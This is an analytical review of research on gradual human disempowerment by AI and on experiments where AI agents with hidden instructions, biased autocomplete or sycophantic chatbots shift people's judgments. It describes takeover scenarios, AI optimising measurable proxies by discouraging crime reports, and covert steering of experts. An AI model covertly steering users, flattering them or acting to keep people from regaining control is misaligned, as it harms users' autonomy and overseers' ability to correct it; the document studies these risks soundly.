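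To find out, Kallel and El Louadi propose following teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting what their members contribute in public. The study would have to separate people who contribute a little less from people who stop altogether, because the second group matters more for collapse. It would still not directly test the threshold of 4, which describes how effort responds to the reward for learning, because it would measure how public contributions respond to AI. To connect the two, researchers would also need to know how much AI reduces the reward and how much of people's effort ends up in public. A study lasting a year or two would capture people's first reactions, but collapse in the model depends on what successive generations choose to learn.

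## Arguments that people could lose influence over institutions for good

Models of feedback and shared errors mostly assume that institutions stay the same while employers hire and people learn. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that AI could change the institutions too, until people had little say in how their economies, governments and cultures developed. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case for the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and added that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

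Permanent disempowerment is a much stronger claim than widespread delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for it: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to get it back. A city council that lets software set its bus timetable has delegated a decision, but it can still change the software's goals, overrule it or buy a different product. If the council lost those options, it would have permanently lost its influence over the buses, even if its members still met and voted.

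### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes, consent and attention, which gives those in charge a reason to keep the population fed, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

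In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Shops sell coffee to people because people have money, and most people have it because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An idea that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do.

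Historians and economists can test these arguments. The closest thing to a natural test is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens' work. Such governments tend to be less answerable to the public. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to a future government that lives on taxes from AI, but asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on public jobs and services for their citizens. They are better examples of governments that keep their citizens comfortable but give them little say.

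Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, although pensioners vote and many have children who do work. So a government's need for its citizens' labour is only one of several things that give them influence. Nobody knows how much influence the others would preserve without it, because no country has ever tried to run its army, offices and factories with hardly any people.

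### What AI would change

The rest of the argument consists mainly of predictions. The largest is that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work, including management and government. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved on to others. If AI can also do the new tasks, workers may have no others to move to. Steady progress would be enough for this to happen, as long as it continued, and Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a sudden leap in ability.

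They also predict that competition will push organisations to delegate more than anyone would like. This could happen even if no manager changes her mind. Suppose a firm with 1% of a market stops having people review its software's decisions, and as a result grows 10% a year relative to its rivals. Even if no rival ever copies it, the firm will have half the market after about 48 years. With an advantage of 30% a year, it will take between 17 and 18 years.

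The example assumes that dropping human review is profitable. If unreviewed mistakes cost more than reviewers do, firms that keep their reviewers will grow faster. Which costs more probably differs between industries such as advertising and surgery, and it may change as AI improves. A tax or a rule could also cancel the advantage of dropping review, but then the firm would gain by lobbying against it or finding a way around it. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, since a country that relies on human officers and officials may fall behind one that doesn't. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI seems likely to take, which would make the forecast self-fulfilling, like those Collingridge described.

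AI could become a second carrier of culture, alongside people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became available for training later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it is an early case of a pattern that spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily. *Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is weaker than this claim requires. The paper states that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites a 2014 essay, which is too early to establish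 most of that.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that could let healthy institutions correct failing ones, as when a government regulates a market, can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but the government no longer depends on its citizens, who now depend on it for money. *Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to do so while they still have a reason to care. The tax would relieve poverty, but it would not restore the government's dependence on its citizens, because the revenue would still come from AI.

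Institutions affect each other in well-documented ways. The claims that the harmful effects will outweigh the corrective ones and that the result would be permanent are predictions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect permanence. He said that once AI systems did nearly all the work, people would have nothing to replace them with, and the systems would be powerful enough to prevent people from regaining influence.

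Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. To get from the first to the second, one must also assume that these businesses would keep buying up resources for purposes no human has. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of individual conversations, suggests an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams' output reflects human values less well.

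### Earlier versions of the worry

The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that could happen because machine learning is good at getting what people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes, for instance, and an AI system told to reduce that number might do so by discouraging reports. As such systems take over more decisions, society improves its scores but becomes less able to pursue the goals those scores were supposed to represent. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano added that people watching videos of what the systems did might see nothing wrong, because the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for them to follow.

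Christiano described what might happen if developers failed to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic on this point. They argue that the owners' own incentives could cause the harm even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the decisive route, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. As with greenhouse gas emissions, no single contribution looks catastrophic. Kasirzadeh illustrated this route with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before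 2025, fabricated evidence has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into networked household devices to attack power grids.

Accumulative risk ends in a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment might never produce a crisis. People could lose control of an economy while it was growing quickly, crime was low and public services were efficient. The loss of control would then be harder to notice, because after a decade of good growth figures few voters demand the kind of inquiry that follows a financial crash.

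### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Jedlička published a mechanism-based critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička accepts that they were right to look beyond technology, but argues that they describe only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, and leave out negative feedback, such as the organised resistance that met earlier technologies. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better placed to organise than either group.

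Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. If enough people believe the prediction of disempowerment and act to prevent it, they could change the outcome. Countries will probably also diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and political systems. That divergence would make the "global and permanent" disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues less likely.

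The machine-breakers are an awkward precedent, though, because they lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer that differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can keep up. They worry that the strongest economies will end up in the countries whose citizens have the least influence. Whether a country can keep insisting on human judges and officials therefore depends largely on what it gives up by doing so. It can accept slightly slower growth, but probably not the loss of its ability to defend itself.

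Jedlička's critique is most convincing against the idea of a smooth, uniform slide. Jedlička leaves the question of when resistance would succeed to later work, and accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues don't specify when resistance would fail, either. They mention that states with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might predict and suppress a revolt. That may be true of some states, but it is a poor description of how a democracy would respond to a general strike next year.

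### Ownership, votes and law

People might keep their influence without working if they owned the machines and wrote the laws. A retired couple living on dividends has plenty of economic power, and shareholders can dismiss managers who are smarter than they are.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people prosperous for some time, but argue that it may not keep them powerful. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution owning most of what was valuable and lost power to entrepreneurs. In that case, power passed to other people, who had new skills and new kinds of property, and many aristocrats stayed rich. The example suggests that owners of old assets can fall behind in a fast-growing economy, but it doesn't show that shareholders in AI companies would lose control of those companies.

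The distribution of ownership may be a more immediate problem. Most households own little beyond a home and a pension, so ownership would preserve the influence of people who already have capital. Everyone else would depend on votes and laws. Votes keep their legal force when voters lose their jobs, but a legislator who relies on AI to draft a bill, summarise the objections and explain existing law has less independent judgment to offer voters. If laws become too complicated to read without AI, citizens will also struggle to tell whether she did what they elected her to do.

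Such a system would be bad, but voters could still reverse it if elections were free and soldiers and police obeyed the result. They could elect a party that promised simpler laws and human judges. Disempowerment would be permanent only if voters lost that option too. The argument is weakest here, because Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail why governments might neglect voters but only briefly how voters would lose the ability to replace those governments. Their best answer is that governments have always needed people to carry out orders, and some of those people have refused. An army made up mostly of machines would remove that safeguard, even if the laws remained in place.

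### Could AI help people keep control?

AI can also make citizens more powerful. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it has already made lawsuits much easier to file. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can now send her landlord a competent legal claim, and a residents' group can get a thousand-page planning document summarised in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar uses of AI among their own remedies, including delegates that would faithfully represent a person's interests at the speed of an automated economy, and tools for forecasting and collective bargaining.

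Landlords and planning departments can use AI too, but citizens might gain more from it at first. A large company already has lawyers, so an extra one changes little, while the tenant starts with none. That advantage might not last. A court that receives ten times as many claims may use software to sort them. The tenant's AI would then exchange arguments with the court's AI, and neither she nor the judge would read much of them. She could still win more often than before, but whether she had more influence would depend on whether she could tell her AI what she wanted and check that it had followed her instructions.

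Capable AI systems might also warn people that they were losing control. The researcher Carl Shulman raised a version of this objection in a comment on Christiano's essay. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems, meaning ones that mostly pursued the goals people intended, would use them to build better-aligned systems and to undo damage such as manipulation for clicks. He therefore considered a long, slow drift unstable. Either people would use AI to reverse it, or they would already have lost the power to do so and would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the drift could be short, and said developers would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

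A warning helps people less when they already know about a problem but would lose out by acting alone. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, two firms would both hire better people if neither used a shared algorithm. Even if an AI assistant explained this to both firms, neither would have a reason to stop using it. They would need an agreement they could enforce. AI might also help them draft the terms or check that the other side was keeping to them, but somebody would have to ask for that help, and the companies that sell AI have a financial interest in avoiding some of the resulting rules.

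### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offered the best-known alternative to these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected it to transform society over decades because inventing methods, building products with them and getting organisations to adopt them all take time. They argued that people and organisations can keep control throughout, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI.

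In a keynote lecture in July 2026, Narayanan used the history of factories to explain the delay. Factory owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged the whole factory and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change for AI had not really started by mid-2026, even in software. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI cut the time spent on code to zero, an engineer would still need two-thirds of the time to finish the same work, so output would rise by at most 50%. That limit no longer applies if AI also takes over the other two-thirds.

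Unreliability also slows the loss of human influence, because an organisation can't safely remove human review from a system that fails unpredictably. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to detect wrong answers, rose by only five or ten percentage points. This protection would weaken if the systems became more reliable.

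*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The evidence so far partly supports each side. More than a billion people started using chatbots within about four years, far faster than factories adopted electricity. But asking a chatbot a question is much easier than redesigning a ministry, so AI's advice and drafted text may influence people's decisions well before institutions reorganise around it.

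Slow change isn't necessarily safe. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues called gradual could take five years or 50. Extra time helps if people use it to adapt their institutions, but it also lets them get used to each step toward losing influence.

Defenders of the normal-technology view are now closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the view's name suggests. In the keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, and warned that people who use AI agents as black boxes will gradually give up control. Narayanan also argued that automating the peer review of scientific papers would give AI systems control over the direction of research. The two sides disagree about whether such a future is inevitable. Narayanan thinks policy and politics can prevent it, and holds that the normal-technology framework applies unless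 something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that improves them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position on November 10 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced their new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they also expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit its effects. They describe institutions as stabilising but in need of serious reform, and they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in a May essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, for making society more resilient rather than restricting what companies can release.

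Kapoor and colleagues call for reform and ask, for example, whether regulators could make drug testing faster. But the bottlenecks that slow AI down are often people whose approval an organisation has to obtain, such as a doctor, an inspector or a judge. A reform that removes these people, rather than redundant paperwork, might reduce human influence. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, doubt that all such people could be removed. They argue that even AI with human-level general ability would not make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible.

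### What to look for in the next few years

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of national income goes to labour and to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, who creates the culture people consume, and how complicated laws become. They acknowledge that researchers lack an independent standard for measuring how well a society serves its members. Several of the proposed measures would also rise if AI were a normal technology, so they can't settle the dispute alone. Measures for which the two views imply different results are more useful.

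| What to watch | If the argument is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Organisations that keep it lose customers or funding to those that drop it | Organisations that drop it suffer costly failures and bring it back |
| Bargaining power | Strikes and boycotts win less as AI takes over the work | Workers and consumers still win concessions, including over AI |
| Public revenue | Governments that rely more on taxing AI respond less to voters | Voters keep their influence as the tax base changes |
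| Limits on AI | Companies weaken or evade them, and stricter countries fall behind | Limits last, and stricter countries stay competitive |
| Withdrawal | Institutions find it ever harder to stop using systems they dislike | Institutions keep replacing or abandoning systems that fail |

In the short run, employment and wages are poor guides to which view is right. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. Several years of rising pay would therefore fit either view. Layoffs are also ambiguous. Narayanan reports that in the cases he and Kapoor examined, every company that blamed AI for cutting software jobs was also under financial pressure.

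Observers can learn more from attempts to stop using AI, because the argument's boldest claim is that the loss of influence is permanent. Suppose a tax office has used AI to assess returns for five years, and a new government orders it to stop. If the office can hire and train assessors within a year or two at a tolerable cost, its dependence was reversible. But if ministers want to stop and find that nobody still knows how to assess a return, that the law has become too complicated for people to apply, and that neighbouring countries would gain from the delay, then at least one institution has become dependent on AI in the way Kulveit and colleagues predict.

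## Experiments on advice and writing help

Many organisations that hand work to AI keep a person in charge of the final decision. Researchers can test how much that person really decides by randomly assigning people AI systems that secretly lean towards one side or the other. If the two groups' choices then differ by more than chance would explain, the lean caused the difference. In the experiments described here, the AI was there to help participants, who did not know its lean was being studied.

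### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a common assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and runs code.

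The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had paid to join an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to expand or close it. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth expanding, but the board never defined productivity. Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to settle four questions, including how to define productivity, and each had two defensible answers.

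| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Changes over time on enrolled and other farms | Levels on enrolled and other farms, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
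| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members | 81% |

Any of these choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. Suppose the advice raises harvests per hectare by 5%, but farmers spend 3% more to get them. The service meets the board's threshold if productivity is measured per hectare, but fails if it is measured per unit of cost, because productivity then rises by only about 2%.

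For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the best honest case for it, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results. It was allowed to change position if the evidence clearly went the other way.

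On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched its option, which was chosen by coin flip, about half the time. The simplest reading is that the coin determined 72% of the decisions, and the analysts made the other 28% independently, matching the coin by luck in half of those (72 + 14 = 86). The trial's formal estimate of the effect is also 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. Fifty people is a small sample, but large enough to establish an effect of this size.

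This trial compares agents with opposite leans, so the 72-point difference measures how far someone who controls an agent's instructions could change its users' choices, which is close to what performative power measures. It does not show how the same analysts would have chosen without an agent.

Many analysts did not have to change their minds to follow the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When two options are both defensible and a competent assistant gives good reasons for one, accepting it is a sensible way to save time, which probably helps explain why the effect is so large.

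But analysts who already had a preference often deferred to the agent too. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. If the agent then disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% if it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against the plan on two of the main decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

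The fifth coin flip had less effect. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the service, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. With about 25 people in each group, this gap could easily be chance, and detecting it reliably would take about 116 per group. The earlier choices had already largely determined the answer. From the four analytical coin flips alone, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the 86% figure.

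A larger sample would not remove the trial's other limits. It used one task and synthetic data, and its agent was instructed to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew statistics but not farming. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, suggests that experienced farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. This seems likely for the productivity measure, since anyone who has run a farm probably has a view on whether costs should count. It seems less likely for the choice of statistical method, since the analysts had expertise in statistics and still followed the agent 82% of the time.

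*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) offers some support for the idea that expertise protects people. Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science used the same AI agent on a test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. However, these professionals had real errors to catch, while both options in the farming trial were defensible, so even a careful check would have found nothing wrong.

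The agent also appears to have improved the analysts' work. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The group without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. According to 凤凰网, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. Still, an employer that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might well get more mistakes.

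### What people say influenced them

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated an argument the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who had followed it on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100). According to Wright, six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but nobody suspected that the agent's views came from a coin flip.

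The evidence doesn't fully support Wright's conclusion that the analysts were apparently passing off the agent's analysis as their own without knowing it. The analysts were asked why they chose an option, and someone who learns a good reason from a colleague will normally give the reason without mentioning the colleague. Some of the repeated arguments may also be standard ones that a trained analyst would have given anyway. When asked more directly in the questionnaire whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's, so nearly half gave the agent at least equal credit. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, but left out how they had reached them.

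Explanations that leave out the agent's role are a poor measure of its influence, whatever the reason for the omission. A manager who read the 50 explanations would find the agent mentioned in very few of them, although it had determined most of the choices. Turner (2026) likewise concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its effect. An analysis may look sound but depend on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

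Logs of who decided what can have the same weakness. Anthropic used an automated classifier to attribute each decision in ordinary coding sessions to the user or to Claude. The classifier credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. But if an agent recommends yield per hectare and the analyst types "yes, use that", a classifier could reasonably credit the analyst with the decision.

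User satisfaction is also a poor warning sign. In an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), most participants called an advisor helpful even though it had a hidden objective to steer them towards a worse option.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

People who ask for advice know they are receiving it, but people using autocomplete may not. The system suggests the next few words as they write, and they accept them or type something else. In an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that when an assistant was biased for or against social media, its users were twice as likely to take its side in their paragraphs as people who wrote without AI. Its users were also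 significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

A change in writers' attitudes matters more than a change in their text, because a person in a hurry might accept a suggested sentence and still disagree with it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that examined the attitudes of 2,582 participants in all. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing in schools and voting rights for felons. In a survey after the writing task, participants' stated attitudes had moved towards the position the assistant was biased to favour. Most participants did not notice the bias.

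The researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that this surprised the team, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation. The difference may be that a misinformation warning gives people a false claim to reject. A suggested phrase in favour of standardized testing may contain nothing false, so a writer who knows the assistant is biased still has to work out what she would have thought without it.

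These experiments show that biased autocomplete can change what people say they believe a few minutes later, but not how long the change lasts. Some of the change could come from the act of writing, since people may report an opinion that fits what they just wrote. The researchers also built in the bias deliberately, and a commercial assistant's bias on the same question could be weaker or absent.

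Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, calling the effect "the subtlest of manipulations." The article warns that a biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy if enough people used it. That depends on the model favoring the same position for every user.

### Why a shared lean matters more than a random one

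In the farming trial, coin flips set the agent's lean, so it pushed about as many analysts one way as the other and the effects roughly cancelled out across the group. Outside a trial, one widely used agent would probably push most of its users in the same direction. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a lean, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, although five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations.

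Suppose 1,000 research teams evaluate the cooperative's service. One measure of productivity puts the benefit at 5% and the other at 2%, and without AI the teams would split evenly between them. If each team's agent favours a measure at random, about 500 teams still report each figure. The average is 3.5%, and readers can see that the answer depends on the measure. If all the agents favour the first measure and teams follow them 86% of the time, 860 teams report 5%. The average rises to about 4.6%, and most of the disagreement that could have warned readers is gone. Another 1,000 studies done the same way would make the result look more solid but add little independent judgment.

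An agent's bias toward one method can visibly affect a field even if many researchers don't use agents. Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 and said AI's "distinctive analytical choices" might affect how people understand the economy and society. Economists were the heaviest users of coding agents, at 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*. If 39% of a field used the same agent and deferred to it as the analysts did, an even split between two methods would become 64% to 36%.

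That is an upper estimate, because economists use agents from several companies, and an agent not told to argue for its choice would probably persuade fewer people. The agent's usual choice might be the better one, in which case more agreement would be an improvement. Human analysts also share leanings, since many learnt from the same textbooks, but an agent, unlike a textbook, can comment on each decision as the analyst makes it.

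### Advice that pulled people away from their first leaning

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 1,510 Americans and found the opposite of another common worry, that AI will push people further in the different directions they had already chosen. The worry arises because chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means flattering users and telling them what they seem to want to hear. On this view, a man inclined to put his savings into shares may hear mostly reasons to do so and invest even more.

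The experiment used 30 decision problems that other researchers had already assembled, so its designers could not pick cases likely to produce a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, what tax someone owed and how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Each person faced ten of the problems. After reading each one, they said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to talk first to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk first to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

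The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and it agreed with participants more than it disagreed in all 30 problems. But the conversations still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned towards a higher answer and people who leaned towards a lower one. In standard deviations, the chatbot's effect on that gap was

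change in gap = effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22 SD

Without a chatbot the gap was 1.03 SD, so the conversations closed about a fifth of it. The two effects were opposite and nearly equal in size, so they almost cancelled out in the overall average. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 problems. Only the question about coffee showed even weak statistical evidence of people moving apart.

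Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields who predicted the result before seeing it, 82% expected people to move further apart. Only 10% expected them to converge at least as much as they did. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking the experts about sycophancy first may have made them expect more harm from it.

Sycophancy still reduced the convergence. The chatbot with extra instructions raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the convergence almost disappeared when people used it (0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero). But it didn't push people further apart than deciding alone did.

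Conlon and Schwardmann think people extract information from the advice and discount the flattery they expect. Suppose a chatbot's information supports investing $40 of a man's $100, but he leans towards investing more, so the chatbot presents it as supporting $50. If he is used to $10 of flattery, he subtracts it and invests $40. If a new chatbot exaggerates by $20, he still subtracts only $10 and invests $50. The results fit this explanation fairly well. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less. In problems with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 SD.

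To check whether their chatbot was unusually mild, the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. Most were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and there was no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that companies have little to gain from adding flattery.

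This is strong evidence against the idea that brief AI advice generally makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about someone who discusses a failing marriage with a chatbot every night for months, because people in the experiment dealt with neatly described problems, had at most four minutes to talk and could earn a small bonus for staying on topic. Conlon and Schwardmann answer critics of their choice of problems by saying that most experts had predicted divergence in these same problems. That rebuts the charge that they picked easy cases, but it doesn't show what happens in long, personal conversations.

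Their result is also more consistent with the farming trial than it first appears. In both experiments, people moved away from their first inclination after talking to an AI system. In the farming trial, a coin flip determined the direction, whereas the chatbots in the other experiment gave the information they normally would. People benefit from moving closer to that information if it is good, but if it is slanted, the convergence could be the start of a monoculture.

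### Do people's choices become more alike?

When opposite-leaning groups move closer together, the variety of answers usually falls, though perhaps not by much. Suppose half of the people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment leaned each way, and the spread within each half stayed the same. Narrowing the gap between the halves by 0.22 SD would reduce the overall spread of answers by only about 5%. People converged about as much on problems that depend on personal preferences as on those with a correct answer. It is good for more people to give the right tax figure, but it is less clear whether people should agree more about how much to give a stranger.

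The question matters more for creative work, because variety is part of its value. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers who did not know which writers had received help rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable. The less creative writers gained the most. But those with access to AI ideas also wrote stories that were more similar to one another, which someone reading a single story would not notice. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the AI while the stories as a group become less varied.

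Scientists can also compare AI's choices of research method with the choices that many human experts made on the same data. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each agent did the whole study 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

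The agents used a variety of methods, and Codex's range was about as wide as the human teams'. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models in its 20 studies, nearly three times Codex's 359. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams', and all three groups most often found no clear effect.

In some ways, the agents' analyses varied less than these totals suggest. Codex used the same basic statistical technique, ordinary least squares, in 95% of its runs. Of the statistical models from a sample of 20 human teams, 22% showed that immigration significantly reduced support and 19% showed that it significantly increased it. For Claude Code, the figures were 19% and only 4%. When the two agents combined several policy questions into one scale, their estimates differed from the human teams' estimates in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the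 scale from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

The results of the immigration study and the farming trial, in which Claude Code made the same five choices in 91% of runs, seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. The immigration task let an agent try dozens of methods in a single run, whereas the farming task made it choose one option at each step. An agent could explore widely and still give the same advice whenever a user asks which method to choose. A scientist who publishes every version of the analysis would benefit from the exploration, but one who asks for a single recommendation might get the same answer as everyone else.

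Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents instructions that might bias them. When a prompt described the researcher as opposed to immigration, both agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed nearly the same. By contrast, a reanalysis of the original project linked the human researchers' prior views to both their methods and their conclusions.

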